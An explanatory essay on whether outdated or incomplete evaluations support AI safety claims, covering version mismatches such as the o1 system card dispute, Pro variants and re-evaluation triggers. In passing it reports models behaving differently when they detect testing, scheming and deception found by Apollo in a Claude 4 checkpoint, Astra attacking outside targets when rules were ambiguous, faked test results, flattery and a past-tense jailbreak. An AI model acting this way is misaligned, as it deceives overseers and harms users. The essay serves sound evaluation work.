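# Judging whether outdated or incomplete evaluations show that an AI system is safe

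## What it means to call an AI system adequately evaluated

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what someone can make it do. AI companies run evaluations during training, before release and after release, and government institutes and outside research groups run others. When a company calls a new chatbot or coding assistant safe, the claim normally rests on these tests. Even if the testers were competent and honest, the claim can be wrong because they tested an earlier version of the system or checked for only some of the ways it could do harm.

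"The system" includes the trained model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation), the tools the model can use, the safeguards around it and the amount of computation it can use for each answer. The *tested version* is the exact combination of these that evaluators tested, and the *deployed version* is the exact combination that people use. Sometimes the tested version contains only a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model at one point in its training.

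### What an evaluation measures

Capability is what a system can do when someone tries hard to get the most out of it. Evaluators might test whether an AI agent, a system that takes actions such as running code, can break into a practice network. In an uplift study, they give one group of novices the model and another only a search engine, then compare how far each group gets with a laboratory task. *Elicitation* is the effort to bring out a model's full abilities. When elicitation is weak, a low score mostly reflects the evaluators' lack of effort rather than the model's limits.

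Tendency, which researchers usually call propensity, is how the system behaves when nobody is steering it towards good or bad behaviour. For example, a coding agent that cannot finish a task may report this or fake a passing result.

*Safeguards* are measures that limit harm, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and restricting who gets access. A red team (a group that plays the attacker) tests how strong they are by trying to get past them with disguised or persistent requests.

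A result about one of these properties is weak evidence about the others. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats capability and propensity as separate inputs to any judgement of harm: capability tests show what damage is possible, and propensity tests bear on how likely the system is to do it. If a model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent, its propensity and safeguards hardly matter for that risk. Once it can, the case for safety depends entirely on them, and a developer can change both within hours by editing a system prompt or a filter. Propensity is also hard to test because, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so good behaviour under test may not carry over.

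How a test is set up also affects its results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and that results from one format alone did not predict the size of the gap. A developer who has only multiple-choice results therefore cannot correct them by subtracting a fixed amount.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a related criticism of refusal rates in a paper that Business Standard covered in November 2026. A model that refuses every question about suicide scores well on this measure, although a person in distress may need sympathy and a pointer to human help. Single-prompt tests also miss harmful requests that are spread over several questions. In Anthropic's example, a user seeks help with a romance scam one piece at a time, under the pretext of helping a widowed relative, and each question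 looks harmless on its own.

### Who relies on the claim, and where they read it

The developer is the first to rely on its own evaluations, to decide whether to release the system. Regulators use them to judge whether a company has met its legal duties. A hospital or bank that buys the system can seldom repeat the tests and mostly has to trust the results, and most of the public reads no more than a headline about them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds insurers and investors to those who rely on evaluations, and says that all these outsiders can see few details of how companies build, test and safeguard their systems.

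Someone judging an AI system's evaluations is most likely to encounter a *system card*, a developer's public report on a particular model's tests and safeguards (some developers call it a model card). A *safety framework* is the developer's standing policy on which risks it tests for, when it tests, and how it will respond to the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine addressed when or how often to run evaluations, and only seven stated an intention to elicit the model's full capabilities. The policies have grown since, but Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found that they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, properly independent audits and clarity about who decides.

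A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer has to write down the steps from the results to that conclusion, so critics can challenge them. A system card can list results and leave readers to draw the conclusion themselves.

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines an audit of a leading AI developer as rigorous third-party verification of its safety and security claims, based on deep access to non-public information. Current practice falls well short of this definition because most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products. When assessments go further, the developer can substantially influence their timing, their scope and what gets published. A certificate states that a system or company met a named standard on a given date, and it is about as reliable as the examination behind it.

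Outside testers often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Charnock and colleagues argue that wider access would reduce false negatives, in which a test misses a danger that is present. They propose three levels of access, from "black-box" (the tester can send prompts and read the answers) to "white-box" (the tester can also inspect the model's internals). A system described as "independently tested" could have been tested at any of these levels.

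### The EU Code

The *EU Code* is the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that independent experts wrote and the European Commission published on July 10, 2025. The chapter is meant to help providers of the most advanced general-purpose models meet their duties under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires them to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate large-scale ("systemic") risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

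Sources differ on how much legal protection companies get from signing the EU's Code of Practice. The European Commission says on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that it and the AI Board have confirmed the Code as an adequate tool, and that signatories can show compliance with the AI Act by adhering to it. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote of a "presumption of conformity". However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states among its objectives that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. This last reading is the safer one because it comes from the document that companies sign.

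A company that doesn't sign the Code must still comply with the Act and show its compliance some other way. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the Code also informs how the Commission judges those alternatives. The Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over these providers since August 2, 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, and that some concerned safety, security and independent external evaluation.

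### Three claims that people run together

A press release about a new model will often slide between three statements:

- **The compliance claim:** "we ran the tests we promised."
- **The no-finding claim:** "the tests found no danger."
- **The safety claim:** "the system is safe to use."

The compliance claim is the easiest to check, at least for someone with access to the records, and it depends entirely on what the developer promised. Under the EU Code, signatories reviewing their safety frameworks assess *adherence* (whether they followed the framework) separately from *adequacy* (whether the framework is appropriate for the risks). A company can fully adhere to an inadequate framework. In METR's comparison, Meta's framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind's also covered harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers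 did not intend), so a claim to have followed the framework would have meant quite different things at the two companies.

The no-finding claim depends on how sensitive the tests were, meaning how likely they were to reveal a danger that was there. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks does not imply that the risks are low, particularly when a red team had limited access or resources. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed with Anthropic overall, but its main disagreement was over the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, the part of the testing that looked for bad tendencies. The model might have noticed that it was being evaluated, and METR knew of some low-severity misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. A reader can therefore accept Anthropic's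 broad conclusion and still give the clean result less weight than its wording suggests.

Besides good tests, the safety claim needs a statement of what the system will be used for, who will use it, which safeguards will be in place, and how much remaining risk is acceptable. Test results cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. Developers currently decide that themselves, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating their decisions before release. A safety claim also needs to specify which models it covers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines a different Anthropic risk report, states in a footnote that the report and the review make claims only for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and do not apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

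An AI system is *adequately evaluated* if its tests were recent, broad and sensitive enough to support a particular safety claim. The same results may be adequate for a two-week trial among a company's own staff but not for a public launch, so the phrase has a definite meaning only when the claim is stated.

### Stale evidence and narrow evidence

Test results are *stale evidence* if they predate a change in the system, its use or testing methods that could alter them. Suppose a company tests a customer-service chatbot in March, when it has no access to account details, and finds that it never reveals any. In May the company connects the chatbot to the live account database but keeps citing the March result in its sales brochure. Real cases are usually subtler. For example, OpenAI's system card for its o1 model reported some tests of a near-final checkpoint.

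*Narrow evidence* consists of test results for only some of the risks, users or conditions that the claim covers. Suppose a company tests a homework tutor in English for insults and sexual content, then advertises it as safe for children everywhere. A Finnish twelve-year-old asks it in Finnish how to lose weight quickly. The tests were sound and up to date, but they covered neither the language nor the topic. Similarly, OpenAI's release tests for a GPT-4o update did not track flattery, and the company withdrew the update in 2025 because it flattered users. *Coverage* is the share of relevant risks and conditions of use that the tests sampled.

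One change can make an evaluation both outdated and incomplete. Adding a web-browsing tool makes earlier results on harmful advice outdated, and it also creates a risk that nobody had reason to test before, such as the system obeying hostile instructions hidden in a web page. A system whose evaluation is outdated or incomplete may still be safe. The chatbot tested in March may behave well in May, but the March test is no longer a reason to think so.

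### Why old results are hard to replace and hard to trust

Developers have a good argument for reusing old results. Testing a system across eight risk areas, ten languages, three sets of tools and two computing budgets means covering 480 combinations. At one working day each, a single tester would need nearly two years to cover one version. Automation shortens this a great deal for simple question sets, but much less for uplift studies with human volunteers or for expert red-teaming. Meanwhile, the developer may want to change the system prompt next week, and most edits probably change nothing that matters. If every edit required a full round of tests, developers would also delay the edits that fix safety flaws, and users would spend longer with the worse version.

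Reusing an evaluation result after a system has changed means predicting that the change didn't affect the result, and there is little theory to support that prediction for AI systems. Systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet quantifiable reliability thresholds, but Bengio and colleagues point out that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Their survey describes a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models (trained them a little further) to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed similar to those of more reliable models. In another study in the survey, researchers got past safety training by rewording harmful requests in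 the past tense. A developer relying on intuition could easily have dismissed either change, of tone or of tense, as trivial.

The first of those studies also shows that retesting can miss problems, because a developer who reran the same benchmarks after the change would have seen little wrong. Retesting helps only if it covers what the change affected.

The EU Code takes a middle course. Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before they place a model on the market and again under certain later conditions, but they "need not duplicate" earlier assessments that are still appropriate to the model's risks. Between full assessments, they run lighter evaluations at trigger points they set in advance, based on time, training compute, development stage, user access or the tools available to the model. Each is one kind of *re-evaluation trigger*, a stated event or date after which someone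 must repeat or review the tests. The arrangement is sensible, but it depends heavily on the judgement that an old assessment is "still appropriate", which requires knowing exactly which version the evaluators tested and how it differs from the one in use.

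## Checking whether the tested version is the version in use

An assessor first rewrites the safety claim in a form that someone could disprove. One workable form is *version S, used in conditions C, keeps risk A below level R, as of date T*. For example, "Our banking assistant is safe" might become "build 4.2 of the assistant, used by adult customers in the bank's own app, reveals another customer's data in fewer than one conversation in 100,000, as of June 1". Public statements usually omit some of these details, so the assessor has to get them from the system card or the developer.

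A product name does not identify a version. The *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) reported a test in which GPT-4o played a maths tutor told not to give away an answer. It resisted users' attempts to trick it 33% of the time. Eight weeks later, the *o3-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reported 62% for GPT-4o on the same test. In between, OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to prioritise the system's instructions over the user's. A GPT-4o score quoted without a date could therefore have been wrong by a factor of nearly two.

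The level for R sometimes comes from a developer's safety framework. In late 2024, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (its policy on severe risks) rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or below with safeguards in place. The claim behind the release of o1 on December 5, 2024 was therefore roughly that the released version, used through ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer interface (API) with the company's safeguards on, was below "high" in all four areas as of that date.

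### The version inventory

The assessor then describes S twice, once as evaluators tested it and once as people use it, and compares the two descriptions part by part. Each important test needs its own entry, since developers often run different tests on different versions. This is the inventory for o1, a model that OpenAI trained to write out its reasoning before it answers:

| Part of the system | Tested version | Deployed version |
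|---|---|---|
| Weights | Near-final checkpoint for external red teaming and the Preparedness (severe-risk) tests; December 5 release for the other safety tests | December 5 release, then an improved o1 from December 17 |
| System prompt | Differed by test; some tests set system, developer and user messages against one another | OpenAI's own, plus any message that a customer's developer adds through the API |
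| Tools | Outside evaluators supplied their own, such as a sandboxed computer | Whatever OpenAI or the customer's developer connects |
| Safeguards | Models with and without the final safety training | Safety training, plus filters, monitoring and account suspensions |
| Computing budget | Differed by test; 16 attempts per question in one reasoning test | Ordinary o1, or o1 pro, which uses more computation |

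A mismatch in the safeguards row can be deliberate and useful. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the research group FAR.AI, argues that developers should report results both with and without safeguards. A model may look safe only because it lacks the ability to do harm, and its results then don't show whether the same safeguards would hold in a stronger successor. If the developer tests the model only with safeguards, nobody knows how much damage would follow when someone gets past them.

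Different weights are harder to excuse, and they caused the dispute over o1.

### The o1 dispute

When OpenAI (2024) first published the o1 card on December 5, it said the evaluations covered "the full family of o1 models". It added only that figures for the production model might vary slightly with updates, final parameters and the system prompt. Dylan Patel, an industry analyst, soon pointed out that o1 did worse than its predecessor, o1-preview, on many of OpenAI's benchmarks. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company had not run some of those benchmarks on the release version. It had run the Preparedness tests on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions.

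Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024) that OpenAI had explained its results badly and published figures for the wrong model. He also thought OpenAI had made too little effort to draw out the model's abilities and might have released o1 without running important safety tests on it. He asked OpenAI on December 11 which results described the released model, and two days later he had no substantive answer.

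On December 19, OpenAI added a section to the card that named the two checkpoints and listed which tests had used which. OpenAI explained that the base model had stayed the same, that later training had improved how well o1 followed formats and instructions, and that it had judged the earlier results applicable. A footnote excluded the newer, improved o1 that had launched on December 17, two days before readers got these details.

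Parts of Zvi's post were wrong. He assumed that the results on refusals and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) also came from the old checkpoint, but OpenAI had run those tests on the December 5 release. He presumed that METR had tested the final o1, but the card groups METR's work with the external red teaming, which used the near-final checkpoint. One sentence in the original card saying which checkpoint each test used would have prevented both mistakes. He also went too far in writing that the cybersecurity result "tells us nothing", because an assessor can learn a fair amount about a release by testing a near-final checkpoint with the same base model.

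He was right, though, that the results were likely to understate the risk. Tests of autonomous work depend heavily on following instructions and using the right formats, skills that OpenAI improved after the severe-risk tests. METR estimated that around 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, for instance because the model misused the tools it had. Better instruction-following could turn some of those failures into successes without the model learning anything new about hacking or biology. OpenAI described the Preparedness results as a lower bound on risk, but as Zvi observed, someone deciding whether a model is safe needs an upper bound.

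Roon's defence was that the Preparedness tests are meant to certify that a model is not dangerous, not to show off its abilities. This is partly right. Certification only requires knowing which side of a danger threshold the model is on, so a rough score is enough if the *safety margin* (the distance between the measured result and the level treated as dangerous) is wide. Suppose the threshold is 60% on some test. A little extra training between the tested checkpoint and the release is unlikely to raise the score from 20% to 60%, but it might raise it from 55% to 60%.

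But Roon's argument also makes the choice of version more important. A developer that understates a model's ability in an advertisement loses some sales, but understating it in a safety test can lead to the release of a dangerous model. By Roon's own account, the released o1 was better than the tested one. OpenAI therefore needed to show that the margin was wide enough to cover the difference, but the section it added on December 19 doesn't compare the two checkpoints on any severe-risk test.

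The decision to release o1 was probably still sound. Even Zvi expected that, at worst, o1 deserved a "medium" in more areas than OpenAI had given it, and he would have been surprised by a "high". The framework allowed release with "medium" ratings. The "low" ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy are less certain than the decision they supported.

### What OpenAI did differently with o3-mini

OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, on January 31, 2025. Its card again listed a near-final checkpoint and the launched one, but this time readers had the list from the start, and far fewer tests used the earlier version. OpenAI said it used the near-final checkpoint only for red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants, and that "o3-mini" in the card meant the launched checkpoint unless otherwise noted.

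Testing the right version mattered more for o3-mini than it had for o1, because o3-mini was the first model that OpenAI rated "medium" for autonomy. That rating left less room for error in the remaining autonomy tests, which were now run on the right version.

All the tests that OpenAI did not repeat on the launched version relied on people, which is probably why it did not repeat them. A developer can rerun an automated question set quickly, but a jailbreaking contest takes longer. Gray Swan, a company that organises these contests, opened the near-final checkpoint to attackers on January 4, almost four weeks before launch. Attackers succeeded 3.6% of the time, against 1.9% for o1. The launched version had the same base model as that checkpoint and the later changes were small, so 3.6% is a reasonable estimate for the launched version, but an assessor should record it as an estimate because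 OpenAI never launched the checkpoint itself.

OpenAI also gave outside testers later versions than before. It stated in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside testers of o3, the larger model in the series, received the final launch candidates as well as early checkpoints. A launch candidate can still differ from the launched version, though the difference should be small.

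### "Pro" versions without their own card

Two systems with the same weights can differ in what they can do if one spends more computation on each answer. OpenAI sells the versions that use more computation as "Pro", and critics have objected since at least o3-pro that the company releases them without their own system cards.

The argument resumed in March 2026, when Mahajan and a co-author reported in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* that OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking but none covering GPT-5.4 Pro, which was probably the best model in the world for some risky tasks, such as biological research. Mahajan had discovered the problem when he accidentally ran a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, spending $6,000 of his co-author's computing money. He noticed that the scores were much higher, then found no system card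 to check them against.

The two authors soon corrected their post after a commenter pointed out that Pro versions appear to use the same weights as the ordinary model, with added software that produces several lines of reasoning and picks the best. On this view, if the model is safe even when someone builds malicious software around it, it must also be safe with OpenAI's own software. A user can also get fairly close to the Pro version by asking the ordinary model the same question many times and having a model choose the best answer.

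OpenAI had given a similar reason in its GPT-5 card. The Pro setting was the same model with more computation running in parallel, so OpenAI considered its results for the ordinary version "strong proxies" and did not repeat most of the tests. It did test the Pro setting in biology because, as the card explains, parallel computation can raise scores and the model was already near the "high" threshold there. One of the post's two authors acknowledged this in the comments.

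Extra computation can raise a model's score substantially without any change to its weights. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. If it makes 16 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95<sup>16</sup>, or about 56%. A system that could always recognise a successful attempt would therefore score about 56% instead of 5%. Real gains are smaller, because repeated attempts tend to fail in the same way and the system sometimes picks the wrong answer.

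The commenter's argument therefore holds only if the evaluators gave the ordinary version a comparable computing budget, with many attempts and a good way of choosing among them. If they did, a separate test of the Pro version would add little. If they scored single attempts, they measured a weaker system than the one OpenAI sells. The exception for biology in the GPT-5 card follows the right principle, since testing a proxy is good enough when a model is far from a threshold but much less so when it is close.

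Mahajan and the co-author conceded that they should have looked harder into what Pro models are, and they thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, but they kept their main recommendation. They think OpenAI plainly regards Pro as more capable, because it charges more for Pro, lists it separately in its API and publishes separate benchmark scores for it. That seems right, but outsiders still cannot tell whether OpenAI ran safety tests on GPT-5.4 Pro internally. The question still matters because The Next Web (2026) reported a separate Astra Pro variant for paying customers when OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September.

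### How developers now state the version

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is much more specific than the original o1 card about the conditions of each test. According to the card, OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests on the bare model, without the filters it uses in production, and ran the tests of whether the model deceives users without the standard developer prompt included in its products. It also tested the model's behavior in simulated workplaces with and without a "confirmation policy", an instruction to ask the user before taking actions such as making a purchase. Users get this policy by default.

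In those paired results, a policy of a few lines cut the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. For Astra, the same policy cut that rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and the rate at which Astra leaked data rose from 4.3% to 4.5%. An assessor who had only the Sol figures could not have worked out the policy's effect on Astra.

The Astra card also describes simulated hacking exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute. When the rules did not mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules forbade internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The weights were the same, so a claim about this risk has to specify the instructions as part of C. The institute also used other AI models to simulate the responses of Astra's tools, and it cautioned that Astra might behave differently with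 real tools.

The card is vaguer about the weights that some outsiders tested. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, evaluated what OpenAI calls a "near-final, representative version". The passage does not name the checkpoint or list what changed afterwards, so readers have to take OpenAI's word that it was representative. OpenAI had filled this gap for o1 and o3-mini by naming both checkpoints.

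A dated change log at the top of the card makes up for some of this. On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores because it had misconfigured the earlier tests, and on September 29 it added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An assessor who used a copy downloaded on launch day would have had the wrong health scores and no information about dots.

One Anthropic risk report limits its claims to models no more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, whereas OpenAI's o1 card names checkpoints. With a capability limit, a small update does not immediately put a model outside the claims. However, someone then has to run more tests to establish that the updated model is no more capable than Opus 4.6.

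In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers. For biological and chemical risks, it recorded that final safety tests had used the released version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok-4 and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. It made no such entry for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro or Meta's Llama 4, so it is unclear whether those two companies tested the released versions. Testing the released version proves little by itself. For GLM-4.6, the institute found no mention of tests for cybersecurity, autonomous AI research or scheming.

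Outside testers sometimes work on an older version even when the developer tests the final one. *nostalgebraist's shortform* describes a case from Anthropic's Claude 4 card in which Apollo found so much scheming and deception that it advised against deploying the model at all. Apollo had not tested the version that Anthropic released, and Anthropic believed that a test of that version would have been more reassuring. An assessor should ask what changed between versions whether the old result is alarming, as it was here, or comforting, as it was for o1.

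nostalgebraist objected that Anthropic was bound to expect a better result, because it had kept adjusting the model until a checkpoint looked aligned. Retraining after a bad result is a good use of testing. The trouble is that when a developer uses its tests to decide when to stop training, passing them becomes weaker evidence, as the model may have improved on the tests more than it improved in general. A fresh evaluation by Apollo of the released version would have been the obvious remedy.

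### What to ask when a card is silent

Many cards include a sentence like the one in OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, which warns that figures for the production model may vary slightly with updates, final parameters and the system prompt. It is a fair warning, but it gives the assessor nothing to put in either column of the inventory. The first o1 card had nearly the same sentence while OpenAI's severe-risk results came from another checkpoint. An assessor who finds only this should put these questions to the developer:

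- Which checkpoint did each test use, by its exact name, and which one did customers receive on date T?
- When did the developer freeze the weights, and which tests did it finish before then?
- What further training took place after each test, and what was it meant to improve? Better instruction-following may sound harmless, but it can raise scores on dangerous tasks.
- Who decided that earlier results still applied, and did they compare the two versions on even a few of the same tests?
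- Did the tested system have the same system prompt and tools as the product, and were its safeguards on or off?
- How many attempts and how much computation did the evaluators allow, and does any paid tier or API setting allow more?
- Did outside testers get the same version as the developer's own staff, and for how long?
- What has the developer changed since it published the card, including new products that run on the same model?

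If the developer does not answer, the assessor should write "unknown" in the inventory rather than copy the entry from the other column. The two versions are usually similar, but a copied entry would show a match that nobody has checked.

Outsiders can do a little checking by running one of the card's public benchmarks on the live system. Both the o1 and the Pro disputes began when someone noticed inconsistent scores. If the gap between the live system's score and the published one is larger than chance and differences in test set-up can explain, the versions are probably different. A matching score is weaker evidence that they are the same, since a developer can change how a model handles one kind of dangerous request without changing its average on a general benchmark.

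## Deciding whether a change calls for new tests

When the deployed version differs from the tested one, the old results still apply if the change could not plausibly use up the safety margin and does not create a way to cause harm that the tests never covered. Suppose a bank's assistant reveals another customer's data in 1 of every 200,000 conversations, and the bank's limit is 1 in 100,000. A change that could double the rate would use up the margin, so the bank should rerun the test. If the bank instead lets the assistant make payments, the leak rate may stay the same, but the bank now needs to test for mistaken and fraudulent payments, which the old test did not cover.

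The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, rewording the rules changed how often GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets by a factor of thirty. But a developer could rewrite thousands of lines of a chatbot's interface code without affecting anything the evaluators measured.

### What each kind of change can alter

Further training changes the weights, so it can alter abilities, tendencies and trained-in refusals together. An assessor can use the purpose of the training to decide where to look first, but the effects can spread well beyond that purpose. For example, when researchers trained models to sound warmer, the models also began to make more errors. An assessor should therefore treat every earlier result as open to question. An old result is still usable if the model passed by a wide margin, or if the developer has compared the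 old and new versions on some of the same tests.

A new system prompt leaves the weights unchanged and mainly affects how the model tends to behave and how well it resists manipulation, so the developer should rerun the tests of propensity and safeguards. The developer can usually skip an uplift study with human volunteers, because a page of instructions rarely gives a model biological knowledge that it lacked. A prompt's effect also depends on the model, as OpenAI found with its confirmation policy, so a developer that moves a tested prompt to a new model needs to test it again.

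Tools let a system act on what it knows. Suppose a model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks and 70% of its failures are spurious, roughly the share METR estimated for o1. If better tools fixed half of those spurious failures, its score would rise to 48% with no further training. METR did not run that experiment, and bad tools would not explain every spurious failure, but the calculation shows why an assessor should not dismiss a new tool as a product feature. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that METR does not present as its own recommendation, has the developer run a light round of tests before giving a model new tools. It is right to test first, because users may find the new abilities within hours of release.

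A larger computing budget usually raises capability. The model in the earlier example succeeds in 5% of attempts, so going from 4 independent attempts to 16 would raise its chance of at least one success from 19% to 56%. The assessor should compare the test's budget with the largest budget a customer can buy, rather than assume the test was generous. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic (2026) found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation methods, such as keeping the best of many sampled answers or prompting the model to reason step by step. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

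Changes to safeguards can look smaller than they are. Suppose a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, and the developer loosens it because it keeps blocking chemistry teachers. If it now stops 98%, the catch rate has fallen by one percentage point, but twice as many dangerous requests get through. Developers seldom publish a numerical limit that such a change could breach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2026) scored twelve companies' frameworks, and no company got more than 10% for setting numerical thresholds for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

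### Systems that learn while people use them

Developers normally freeze a model's weights before they test and release it, so each change has a date. If a model kept learning from its users, it would change continually, and no one could date each change. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, uses an invented coding assistant called CodeBot as an example. CodeBot's weights update whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion.

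CodeBot passes its tests, goes on sale and keeps learning from its users. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting such flaws. Other users object when it refuses a request, and most of them turn out to be honest professionals, so it learns to give way more often. New learning can overwrite its refusal training because both are stored in the same weights. After six months, neither the capability result nor the refusal result describes the system people are using, even though nobody has attacked it.

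This differs from a chatbot remembering a user's name or looking up a document, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. A developer can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a single harmful habit from a model's weights. Memory can still change what a system does, so an assessor should list it in the inventory alongside the tools.

The CodeBot story makes an argument but reports no measurements. In January 2026, its author thought that the most advanced models did not yet learn in this way at scale. The remedies are also at an early stage. In one, the developer measures how far the system has drifted from the tested version and repeats the evaluation once the drift passes a set limit, but nobody has settled how to measure drift. Comparing answers to a fixed set of dangerous prompts would probably be more useful than comparing weights alone, because two models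 with nearly identical weights could respond differently to a dangerous request. A system that keeps learning may also learn from the tests how to pass them. The developer could avoid this by testing a frozen copy, although the copy would start to go out of date immediately.

### The triggers developers have set for themselves

Many re-evaluation triggers use *effective compute*, the computation used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer doubles the computation and also finds a method that gets the same result with half the computation, effective compute rises fourfold.

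Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied until February 2026, required a comprehensive new assessment of a model after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had built up. The time limit was meant to catch improvements that the compute figure misses, since better prompts, tools and fine-tuning can make a model much more useful to an attacker while adding almost nothing to its training compute.

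Version 3 replaced this rule, including its fourfold figure, with regular reporting. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 on July 8, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all the models Anthropic has released to the public, as well as internal models that it has found to pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic does not have to publish a Risk Report with each release, but between reports it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public.

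The new rule is broader in one respect, because a Risk Report has to discuss safeguards and the overall level of risk as well as test results. It is looser about the tests. Each report includes evaluation results for the models it covers, but the policy's section on Risk Reports sets no maximum age for them, so an autumn report could include a test from spring. The rule is also looser about changes to safeguards. Anthropic undertakes either to keep to the safeguards it has described or to report noteworthy changes, generally in a later Risk Report, so outsiders could wait up to six months to hear that a filter had changed.

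Any trigger that compares two models must also specify which earlier version to measure from. Suppose a developer makes ten updates in a row, each raising effective compute by 15%. Each update looks unimportant compared with the previous version, but together they multiply effective compute by 1.15<sup>10</sup>, or slightly more than 4. A fourfold trigger catches this only if the developer measures from the last fully tested version. Under Anthropic's current rule, the starting point moves each time the company publishes an analysis of the relevant risks, including in a system card. This works if the analysis in the card is thorough. If the company instead publishes a series of brief notes reporting little change, a model could change a great deal without another serious test.

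OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely more on judgement. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as METR quotes it, requires strong safeguards before release for a model that reaches "High" capability, and during development for one that reaches "Critical". OpenAI has to test a model to know which level it has reached, but Stelling and colleagues gave the framework no credit for a regular schedule of retesting. They also compared two versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and found that the wording had weakened. In version 2.0, red-teaming and revised threat models *would* lead the company to update its safety case. In version 3.0, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", and the company no longer lists what that monitoring should draw on.

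The template from METR, which draws mainly on the EU Code, is more specific than any of these. It has two levels of testing. The developer runs light, possibly automated tests at each doubling of effective compute, after each phase of further training, before giving new teams access or using the model for significant internal operations, and when the model shows new abilities on benchmarks. It runs a full assessment whenever there is a material change in what the model can do, tends to do or can access, or in how it is set up. It also runs a full assessment of its most capable models on the market every six months, with some exceptions. The template leaves a blank where the developer should justify its trigger points. This is fair, because nobody has shown that testing at each doubling of compute is better than testing at each tripling.

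### How soon a fourfold rise arrives

Growth in computation and growth in algorithmic efficiency multiply. Suppose a developer's largest training runs use 5 times as much computation each year, while better algorithms make each unit of computation 3 times as effective. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. If growth is steady, it rises fourfold in 12 × ln 4 / ln 15 months, or about 6 months. If algorithmic efficiency instead grows 6-fold a year, effective compute grows 30-fold a year and rises fourfold in about 5 months.

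These rates are assumptions, because developers often keep the computation behind their newest models secret and researchers have to infer algorithmic gains by comparing models that differ in many other ways. A footnote to Anthropic's policy illustrates ordinary progress with lower figures of 3-fold a year for computation and 3-fold for algorithms, which multiply to 9-fold. It describes a doubled rate of progress as two years' growth in one, or 81-fold. Anthropic treats such a doubling as a warning sign if the automation of research plausibly caused much of it. The table shows how each rate would affect a trigger.

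| Yearly growth in effective compute | Months to twofold | Months to fourfold | Months to sixfold | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold (3 × 3) | 3.8 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 3.0-fold |
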